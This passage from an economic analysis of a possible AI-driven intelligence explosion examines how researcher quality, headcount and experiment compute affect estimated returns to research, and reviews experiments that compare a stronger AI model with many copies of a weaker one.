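Leaving the average quality of researchers out of the data biases the estimate if quality has a trend, but not if it stays constant, because the constant θ then absorbs it.

Suppose software efficiency grows by 1.0 log point a year and headcount by 0.8, so that the estimated r is 1.25. Now suppose that the field attracts weaker people as it expands, and that average quality, measured in ordinary researchers, falls by 0.1 a year. The effective workforce then grows by only 0.7 a year, and the true return to researchers of constant quality is 1.0/0.7, or 1.43. If average quality instead rises by 0.2 a year, the effective workforce grows by 1.0 and the true return is 1.0. In general,

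estimated r = true r × (1 + growth of quality / growth of headcount)

An analyst who knew only the headcount would report returns of 1.25 whether the true returns were 1.43 or 1.0. As developers ran more copies of the same AI researcher, AI progress would accelerate in the first case but not in the second.

The same trend in quality biases the estimated r more where headcount grows slowly. If average quality rose by 0.02 log points a year, the estimate would be 3% too high for computer vision, where the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year, and 24% too high for SAT solvers, where it grew by about 0.08.

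To correct the bias in the estimated return to headcount, an analyst would already have to know the return to quality, as well as how quality changed. The example measures quality in units of ordinary researchers, but a real record would contain something like years of experience or examination results. Suppose such a score fell by 0.05 log points a year. If the score affects the pace of research as strongly as headcount does, so that γ equals λ, the effective workforce grows by 0.75 log points a year and the true r is 1.33. If γ is four times λ, the effective workforce grows by 0.6 and the true r is 1.67.

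### Did AI researchers get better or worse?

Erdil and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that adjusting research spending for wages may not be enough, because the next researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one already in it. The people with the most talent for a subject, or the most interest in it, often join before it becomes popular. If this dilution happened in AI, headcount grew faster than effective labour, and the published values of r are too low.

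Rapid hiring also suggests dilution, but less strongly than it first appears to. If a company's staff doubles or triples every year and nobody leaves, between half and two-thirds of its employees arrived within the past year. Such a company is inexperienced, but its share of newcomers stays the same while the growth rate is constant, so average experience does not fall and there is no bias. Average experience falls when growth speeds up. New employees may also have spent years doing similar work elsewhere.

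The author counts have a related problem. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted researchers with papers that a database had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). The growth rate in the table implies that this group grew several hundredfold in ten years. Many of the new members were probably established vision researchers who had switched to neural networks, and some of their earlier work may have contributed to the progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that such narrow counts often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a low base.

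Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that ideas cross between fields. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, are common in language models and owe much to work in computer vision. OpenAI also draws on academic research. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of the research input and raise r.

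Other changes push the estimates in the opposite direction. High salaries and prestige may have drawn stronger people into AI. Better equipment and programming tools let the same person achieve more, which looks the same as an improvement in ability in a headcount series. Recently, AI systems have taken over part of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A staff count leaves out this labour, so estimates that include the latest years will attribute to people progress that came from machines. Cunningham and colleagues list the computing that runs AI researchers as a separate input, but found no data on how much companies spend on it.

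The direction of the bias probably differs between data sets, and its size can't be estimated from these arguments. Dilution and the relabelling of existing researchers are most plausible for the author counts, which end in 2022 or earlier, so estimates of r based on them may be somewhat too low. For company staff since about 2025, unrecorded help from AI is probably the larger effect, and it makes r look too high.

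### Why the data cannot reveal the effect of quality

Estimating γ, the response of progress to researcher quality, requires a data series for quality, and none of the estimates above includes one. Even a good series would probably not be enough, for three reasons.

Average researcher quality would have changed too. If it rose or fell smoothly as the field grew, its effect would be as hard to separate from that of headcount as λ is from β in the American data. If quality and headcount had a correlation of 0.99, the 120 observations in ten years of monthly figures would be worth between two and three independent ones for separating their effects.

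The changes were also probably small compared with the noise. In the worked example, a fall in quality of 0.1 a year raises r by 14%, from 1.25 to 1.43. The standard error for Stockfish, which has the best data, is larger, at 18% of the estimate. In the US data, even a roughly thirtyfold rise in the number of researchers had no statistically detectable effect, so a much smaller change in their average ability would be harder to detect.

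Finally, even a precise estimate would apply only to the range of researcher quality in the data. If researchers became 20% more productive over a decade, the measured effect would help predict what another 20% gain would do, but not what AI researchers far better than any person would do.

Ho and Whitfill raise this problem themselves. They write that most people imagine an intelligence explosion as AI systems getting smarter, but most models of it make the systems more numerous, and that an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers, and say there is very little data on the question. They think correcting for this could raise or lower r. The returns to intelligence in research may be extremely high (a large γ in the earlier notation),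 which would in effect raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute (a small ε), so a model that measured research output in intelligence would have a lower r.

Cunningham and colleagues handle this by separating the question into three factors. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in their model is that the following product exceeds 1:

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to training efficiency)

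Historical growth rates supply the first factor, r. The second is the effect of a more capable AI system on research, which depends on "returns to intelligence" that Cunningham and colleagues say are poorly understood. To apply the human estimate of r to AI researchers, they assume that people, AI systems and experiment compute combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that ideas become harder to find at the same rate whichever of them supplies the effort. If better researchers are slowed less as ideas become harder to find, as in the earlier example of ideas that must clear a threshold, this assumption understates the gains from quality.

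### What experiments could measure instead

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they recommend experiments as the best next step. They make three main proposals.

Researchers could run an experiment to find out how much software progress comes from better training data. They would train models with older and newer algorithms on both older and newer data, then compare the improvement from each change. Studies of past papers cannot separate the two effects cleanly, because new algorithms and new data usually arrived together. If most of the progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill say they might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems could also learn to produce better data.

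They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each innovates. Random assignment would solve the problem that Erdil and colleagues could not solve for Stockfish, because promising projects would no longer attract more resources. It would directly measure the effect of experiment compute. It could also provide some evidence about researcher quality if the organisers recorded each person's results and compared people with equal budgets. Luck would account for some of the differences in output, so each person would have to work on several problems before the organisers could distinguish luck from quality.

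The last proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn a lot from cheap experiments. Otherwise, they need training runs close in size to the largest, which few organisations can afford. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the debate.

None of these experiments deliberately varies the researchers' ability. Ho and Whitfill come closest with a passing suggestion to check whether software advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of computing power or from the same researchers repeatedly. If a few people kept producing advances after moving to laboratories with different budgets, that would suggest that ability matters a great deal, but it would not show how many of their colleagues it would take to replace them.

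## Estimates that separate research labour from experiment compute

AI laboratories have been hiring quickly but adding computing power even faster, and they use much of that power to test ideas. An economist who estimates the returns to research from headcount alone will attribute to the staff any progress that came from running more experiments.

### Progress that came from more computing power

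The OpenAI estimate by Ho and Whitfill shows how large this error can be. They combine labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas formula, setting research effort equal to labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3). Under this formula, compute accounted for about three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort between 2022 and 2025.

Suppose OpenAI had hired at the same rate, about 0.85 log points a year, but kept a fixed stock of computers. With r at 0.96, training efficiency would eventually have grown by about 0.27 log points a year, or 31%. It actually roughly tripled every year. A forecaster who used the headcount-only return of 1.3 would expect hiring alone to triple efficiency every year.

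Hardware stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates of r by three for that case. Their central estimates for three fields of AI fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

Compute's share of the budget equals its effect on research only if the company divides its money well. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the budget reflects only what the company believes each input is worth.

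### Ability and compute in computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated the weights from research results instead of budgets. It also tried to measure how good the researchers were, which hardly any other study has done.

They collected 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and recorded each model's training compute and its improvement over the usual baseline of its time. To measure each team's "human capital", they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network compressed data about a paper's authors, such as their past publications and citations, into a single number, then used that number to predict the paper's citations and the standing of its journal. On papers not used in training, the number explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much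 as common measures such as the h-index.

In the pooled data, doubling a team's human capital was associated with 21% to 23% faster progress, and doubling its compute with 11% to 13% faster progress. Human capital therefore gets about twice the weight of compute, the reverse of the weights Ho and Whitfill take from OpenAI's budget.

This does not yet estimate the return to quality. The human capital score is for the whole team, so two excellent researchers could get the same score as four ordinary ones. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the score also has no natural unit, so the size of its exponent depends on the scale they chose. The compute figure covers only the training of the published model, not the failed attempts before it. If a good team needed fewer failed attempts, the compute saved would appear in the results as a benefit of human capital.

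### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines what AI laboratories chose to buy. It estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and progress accelerates when λ is above β, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), λ times labour's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort however much labour there is. Acceleration then requires a negative β, meaning improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human staff of constant size would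 then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate σ, they assume that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of people and computers for the research they want to do. This gives a simple regression:

ln(experiment compute per employee) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by doubling compute per employee, σ is 1. If they instead increase it sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

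The data run to 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the listed years add up to 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu calculated wages by dividing total staff costs by headcount where they had financial statements (DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018). Elsewhere, they used salaries from job advertisements, pay websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

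Experiment compute is the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a given year and took a third of the total because, according to a news report, OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending was 1 to 3 in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research computing and final training runs took 10%. The regression uses only changes in compute per employee, so an error in the ratio would distort the results if the true ratio changed as the companies grew, but not if it stayed constant.

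With these data, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for the doubtful data.

Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version of the model, because a laboratory that trains larger models may need larger experiments. This version replaces experiment compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs that the laboratory could pay for, which adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. The model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and frontier-scale experiments would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

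The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on research compute, which is consistent with the fall in the price of compute if compute can replace people, and with the rise in the price of large experiments if people are of little use without them.

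| Data or method | σ, labour and compute | σ, labour and frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only wage differences due to local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true of the right-hand column, but in the other column, changing how they calculated compute prices moved σ below 1, which makes research labour and compute mild complements rather than substitutes.

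A deeper problem with the frontier-scale result is that experiment compute is always a third of training compute, so every company can run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. The regression therefore estimates how labour combines with an input that never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the high R² of 0.98. However, controlling for training compute changed the results greatly, which it should not have done if the first version of the model were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

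### What the wages capture

These estimates measure the quantity of research labour by headcount. Wages enter only as the price of an employee, so they don't adjust that quantity for researcher quality, even though better researchers usually earn more.

Suppose a laboratory replaces its staff with the same number of people who are twice as good and cost twice as much. A unit of ability costs the same as before, so the laboratory keeps compute per unit of ability unchanged, which doubles compute per person. In the data, wages and compute per employee have both doubled, which looks like a σ of 1 whatever the true value is.

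Unmeasured quality therefore tends to pull the estimate towards 1 from either side, provided that higher pay goes with higher ability. This would bring the results from the two versions of the model closer together, so it cannot easily explain why one gives 2.58 and the other roughly zero. Many of the observations also use an estimated wage for one fixed grade of researcher, which leaves out most differences in ability. Whitfill and Wu list "homogeneous, non-quality differentiated labor" among their simplifying assumptions.

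Even a perfect estimate of σ would show only how well additional labour makes up for scarce compute, not whether a smarter researcher counts as additional labour.

### More labour or better experiments

Most models count a smarter researcher as additional labour. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the number of AI researchers by an adjustment for their quality and treat the product as a number of researchers. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model but notes that it could limit progress.

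The alternative is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale model could represent this with a factor x, which describes how well researchers can learn from experiments smaller than the largest training runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000, and the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

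A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution shows how much depends on this choice. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses it in an essay with almost the same title as Whitfill and Wu's study: Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives labour and compute equal weights. Let P be the pace of software progress, N research labour and E experiment compute, with each equal to 1 today:

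P = (½ · N^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83. With E fixed at 1, N^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as N grows and P approaches (½)^(−5) = 32, so adding labour alone can never make progress more than 32 times as fast.

Suppose researchers improve. If a better researcher only does the work of two ordinary ones, N doubles and the ceiling stays at 32. If better researchers also make each experiment worth two of the old ones, E doubles in effect and the ceiling rises to 64.

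| Labour, compared with today | Pace with ordinary researchers | Pace if each does the work of two | Pace if each experiment is worth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 times | 10.4 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| 100,000 times | 19.9 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Both kinds of improvement are worth the same at today's balance of labour and compute, but better experiments are worth far more when labour is plentiful. The headcount equivalent of doubling the worth of each experiment is 2 in the first row, about 7 with a hundred times today's labour and about 37 with a thousand times. Beyond roughly 27,500 times today's labour, there is no headcount equivalent, because the doubling takes progress past the 32-fold ceiling, which no number of ordinary researchers can reach. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford would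 be literally correct in that range, even if the students' ideas were as good as Radford's and his only advantage were better use of experiments.

Whether better researchers or better experiments speed progress more depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58 and there is a hundred times today's labour, doubling each researcher's productivity speeds progress by 94%, while doubling the value of each experiment speeds it by only 5%. The frontier-scale regression instead implies that labour and compute are near-perfect complements. In that case, extra labour adds nothing once compute is the scarce input, and doubling the value of each experiment doubles the pace of progress.

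### Can better researchers get round a shortage of compute?

Davidson thinks they can, at least for a while. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would also mean that experiments of a given size need less compute. All of these raise the effective value of E in the formula.

He also doubts that estimates from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. Those estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. One study of American manufacturing that sceptics have cited implies a ceiling of about 6 times. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. AI labs can also run smaller experiments, an option with no close equivalent in, say, a washing-machine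 factory. Most importantly for the question of researcher quality, these studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

Studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. His best guess is that ρ for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

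He considers the difference between −0.2 and 0 minor in the early stages, which seems to understate it a little. With a hundred times today's labour, progress is 6 times as fast at −0.2 and 10 times as fast at 0. With a thousand times the labour, it is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

Sceptics answer that some discoveries appear only at full scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a handful of innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If a method brings no improvement in a small model, even a brilliant researcher will not see its benefit by testing it there. Whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones is a crux of the whole debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

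A made-up example shows how this would limit the gains from quality. Suppose each discovery takes 30 units of compute for exploratory experiments and 10 for one full-scale run to confirm it. A researcher who needs half as much exploration makes 1.6 times as many discoveries from the same budget, and one who needs none makes four times as many. The ceiling in Davidson's formula would therefore rise from 32 to at most 128. Better researchers could exceed this limit only if they could do without the full-scale run, for example by working out from theory how a method will behave in a large model.

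Davidson replies that the need for large experiments can't be so strict, because software progress has not slowed over the past ten years even though the world has had enough compute for fewer and fewer of them. The largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. A commenter on his essay objected that the number of experiments may not have fallen within a single company. A laboratory that spends a hundred times as much on each model can still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the main run. Davidson suspects that laboratories used to be able to run more experiments than this, but he is not confident.

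The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in the same discussion. He imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, but staffed by aliens who think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects that it would make progress perhaps a tenth as fast as OpenAI. If so, a company whose staff thought ten times as fast as OpenAI's and were all as good as today's best researchers should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. Otherwise, the benefits of better researchers would have to run out at exactly the present human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

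Perfect complements would require this coincidence. Under that assumption, if labour and compute are in balance today, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress ten times slower, while multiplying it by ten does not speed progress up at all. With ρ at −0.2, the effects are much more even, at 3.6 times slower and 2.8 times faster. Davidson accepts that the aliens are probably the strongest argument against strict dependence on frontier-scale experiments, but adds that a sceptic could still defend that dependence by claiming that the aliens would have no use for more compute. OpenAI's researchers do want more, which suggests that compute already limits them. Greenblatt's comparison also changes speed and quality together, so it cannot be used to separate their effects.

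The quality of researchers may itself depend on experiments. Another commenter argued that researchers acquire good judgement through contact with work at the frontier, and that it goes out of date as the frontier moves. A shortage of compute would then slow researchers' improvement as well as their work. Davidson replies that AI researchers can pool what they learn. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to take its next step, a human expert might learn from 10 of them, whereas every copy of an AI researcher could learn from all 1,000.

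### When a labour estimate understates or overstates quality

The OpenAI figures at the start of this section can show the direction of the error. If AI researchers improve while experiment compute stays fixed, the long-run effect on training efficiency under Ho and Whitfill's formula depends on what the improvement does.

| Effect of the gain in quality | Doublings of training efficiency |
|---|---|
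| Each researcher does the work of two | 0.32 |
| Each experiment is worth two | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.96 |

A forecaster who relies on headcount alone would predict 1.3 doublings. This overstates the gain in all three cases, because the estimate attributes the effects of years of compute growth to researchers. Correcting for compute lowers the estimated return to labour to 0.32. That figure is right for a smarter researcher who only does more work, but it understates the value of one who also makes better use of experiments. If labour and compute are complements, it understates that value more as the number of AI researchers grows and compute becomes scarcer relative to labour.

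The corrected figure can still be too high because it is based on the assumption that σ is 1, which means that additional labour always helps somewhat. If the important discoveries need full-scale experiments that no amount of ability can replace, and smarter researchers only think of more ideas to test, the extra ideas will have to wait for the same computers.

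## Experiments comparing a stronger AI model with more copies

With AI systems, a developer can compare spending a computing budget on training a better model with spending it on running a weaker model more often. No record of human science contains such a comparison. If one attempt by the better model does as well as eight attempts by the weaker one, the gain in quality is equivalent to an eightfold increase in headcount on that task. Most experiments of this kind use tasks that a computer can score, which makes it unusually easy to benefit from extra attempts.

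### Training against search in Hex

An early measurement comes from Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their two sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex-playing programs with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations. A developer can therefore get better play from more training or from a larger search.

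Jones rated saved versions of the networks by playing them against each other, and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute let a player keep its rating with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. No further trade was possible once the search was down to a single position. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could replace each other so easily. He suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

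A larger search differs from more copies because the program uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. But Jones noticed a resemblance to independent attempts. A player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the time, as does a player who draws twice as many random numbers as an opponent when the highest number wins. If Hex worked like that, a stronger player would have a larger pool of strategies to choose from, and its higher quality would be equivalent to a specific number of extra draws. On the evidence he had, Jones could only call the match serendipity. Forecasters have since applied exchange rates like his to AI researchers, but Hex differs from research in that a player can become perfect, after which neither training nor search helps.

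### Eight attempts against one

A developer can run a weaker language model several times and keep the best answer. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared two programming models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), made one attempt at each problem. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, made eight attempts. A program ran the eight answers on visible tests and submitted one that passed, if any did. Separate hidden tests then determined whether the submission was correct.

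| Set of programming problems | Large model, one attempt | Small model, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 89.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 62.7% |

The smaller model's eight attempts also took less time than the larger model's single attempt on the same hardware, because a chip can work on several attempts at once. On these problems, a model more than four times as large was worth at most about eight copies of the smaller one.

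The comparison favours the small model, because visible tests can help choose among its many answers but can't help the large model, which gives only one. A laboratory would let either model try repeatedly. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 33.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with eight attempts, while a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 31.4% with 50 attempts. When both models could retry, even doubling the model size apparently helped more than allowing six times as many attempts, although the compression probably accounts for some of the difference.

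Whether extra attempts can make up for a weaker model depends on why it fails. On BigCodeBench, the large model led the small one by 8.7 percentage points on a single attempt, but by only 1.4 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts. The small model could solve nearly all the same problems, but less reliably. On LiveCodeBench, the large model still led by 5.7 points after 50 attempts, and 57% of the problems had no correct solution even after 500. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students holds strictly for any problem that the weaker model has no chance of solving.

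### Who picks the best answer?

A laboratory with 32 candidate solutions still has to find a correct one. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measures how much performance depends on this step. Its tasks require an AI agent to use a computer's command line, for example to configure a server or repair a program. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task 32 times, and different models were asked to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The table compares the results with a single attempt by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model.

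| | Easier set (TBLite) | Harder set (Terminal-Bench 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, small model picks | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 picks | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Small model, 32 attempts, perfect checker picks | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On the easier tasks, 32 copies of the small model beat one stronger model if a perfect checker chooses among their attempts, but lose if either model has to choose. On the harder tasks, the copies lose even with a perfect checker. In one task, the small model succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times on the same task.

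An imperfect checker can limit what more copies of a model can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. In every 100 attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time gets 10 correct answers and 4.5 wrong ones past the checker, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is 95%. No number of copies of the weaker model can then match the stronger one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on programming that found this limit in practice and found that the best number of attempts is often small.

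Picking the best of several attempts is also difficult in engineering work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a random attempt scored 25.8 points on average. Choosing the attempt with the best score during development raised this to 32.2, and choosing the best attempt in hindsight would have raised it to 38.0. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every check available during development and then scored zero on hidden workloads.

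When answers are short, a vote among the attempts can replace the checker, but adding more attempts eventually stops improving accuracy here too. *PANINI-DR* (2026) tested this on 150 questions that require searching through many documents. Eight runs of an existing system, with a vote on the answer, reached 64.7% accuracy, while a better-designed system reached 73.3% with slightly less computation. Accuracy under voting peaked at seven runs. At least one of the eight runs was right on only 70.0% of the questions, so even a perfect judge choosing among them would have scored below the better-designed system. The 95% interval for the difference between the two systems is wide, from 1.3 to 16.0 points.

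### A hundred copies on one task

Research often needs one very good result, so comparing best results favors copies more than comparing average scores does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, on each of 12 long tasks. These included speeding up code for AI chips, attacking a web browser and writing a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. Each copy worked for 12 hours and could have its work scored along the way. The best of 20 copies achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 copies.

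A simple model explains why the returns fall. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a(N), where a(N) is roughly √(2 ln N) for large N

A better model raises the mean score μ, which raises the best score by the same amount. Extra copies raise only a(N), which grows very slowly. The number of extra copies needed to match a better model therefore depends on how many are already running. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model whose mean score is one standard deviation higher, with the same spread.

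| Attempts by the better model | Attempts the weaker model needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 4 |
| 10 | about 110 | 11 |
| 100 | about 2,600 | 26 |

If a laboratory measured the value of quality using single attempts, it would therefore underestimate that value in a large workforce, as in the earlier example of ideas that must clear a threshold.

The assumption of equal spread matters, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, scored high but varied little from run to run, so repeating it added little. Wang and colleagues also formed teams of ten copies of the small model that could read each other's notes. At equal cost, the best of several such teams beat the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. On the proof, the best of 100 separate copies of the small model scored 19.0 out of 100. Five GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached 47.9, and eight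 teams of the small model reached 52.0 for the same money.

The normal distribution is also only a rough fit. It correctly predicted whether teams would beat separate copies on 9 of the 12 tasks, but did badly where many runs failed or scores clustered near a maximum. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that extra attempts at ordinary machine-learning jobs mainly prevented bad outcomes. Going from one attempt to ten improved the fifth percentile of results about three times as much as the 95th. This is more useful to a company that needs a reliable product than to a laboratory hoping for a breakthrough.

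### Teams, longer runs and a better organisation

Copies that share what they find can do more than copies that work alone. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. But on all four tasks where the experiments included very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

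Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends even more on the kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and giving teams and single agents similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different parts of a company separately, a centrally led team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning in a crafting game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

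More capable models generally scored higher in every arrangement. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, perhaps because coordination took more effort than it saved. That threshold is rough, because the regression behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in new data. On a multiple-choice exam, however, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that two ways of combining models scored 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points higher than a simple vote using similar compute.

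These results cast doubt on using a single duplication exponent, λ. Splitting a fixed amount of work among several agents increased output on the financial task but reduced it on the planning task. An AI laboratory does both kinds of work, so its λ will change with the mix.

In the standard law, an increase in researchers' speed is worth at least as much as the same increase in their number. Giving an agent twice as long is similar to doubling its thinking speed, but on one task, Wang and colleagues found that extending an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours surprisingly raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Running a second agent alongside the first for 6 hours cost the same and raised the average by 5.4 points.

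*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that an agent makes smaller and smaller changes as its record of past attempts grows. The researchers let an agent reach a plateau on a programming contest problem, then gave it 30 more attempts. It improved by 1.6% with its memory intact, and by 4.5% at about half the cost when they erased everything except its best solution. Each figure averages only three runs, but the results suggest that current agents use extra time poorly, not that speed is inherently worth less than more copies. A fast researcher who could start afresh when stuck would have the advantages of a second copy.

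### Experiments on AI research

One of Tan and colleagues' tasks comes from AI research. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model and tries to get the best model from five minutes of training. For the same total cost, four separate agents did no better than one. Four agents that saw each other's solutions and periodically erased their memories improved the result by about 2%. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports a larger advantage from organisation on a version of the same task. Agents that divided themselves into three specialised teams needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. That saving would matter more to a laboratory short of compute for experiments than to one short of ideas.

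Better choices can have a similar effect. PrimeScientist, an automated researcher that plans where to spend its effort, needed fewer attempts than its competitor to get within 10% of the other's best result on five of six tasks (*PrimeScientist*, 2026). *Scientist World* (2026) tested different models on AI research problems with equal computing budgets and found that the leading models did not win by using more compute or trying more things. An AI judge's ratings of how well each model did research had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's score. But the judge also rated how much an attempt had improved the result and whether its ideas had worked, so part of that correlation was built in.

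*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports the largest published difference between model generations. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

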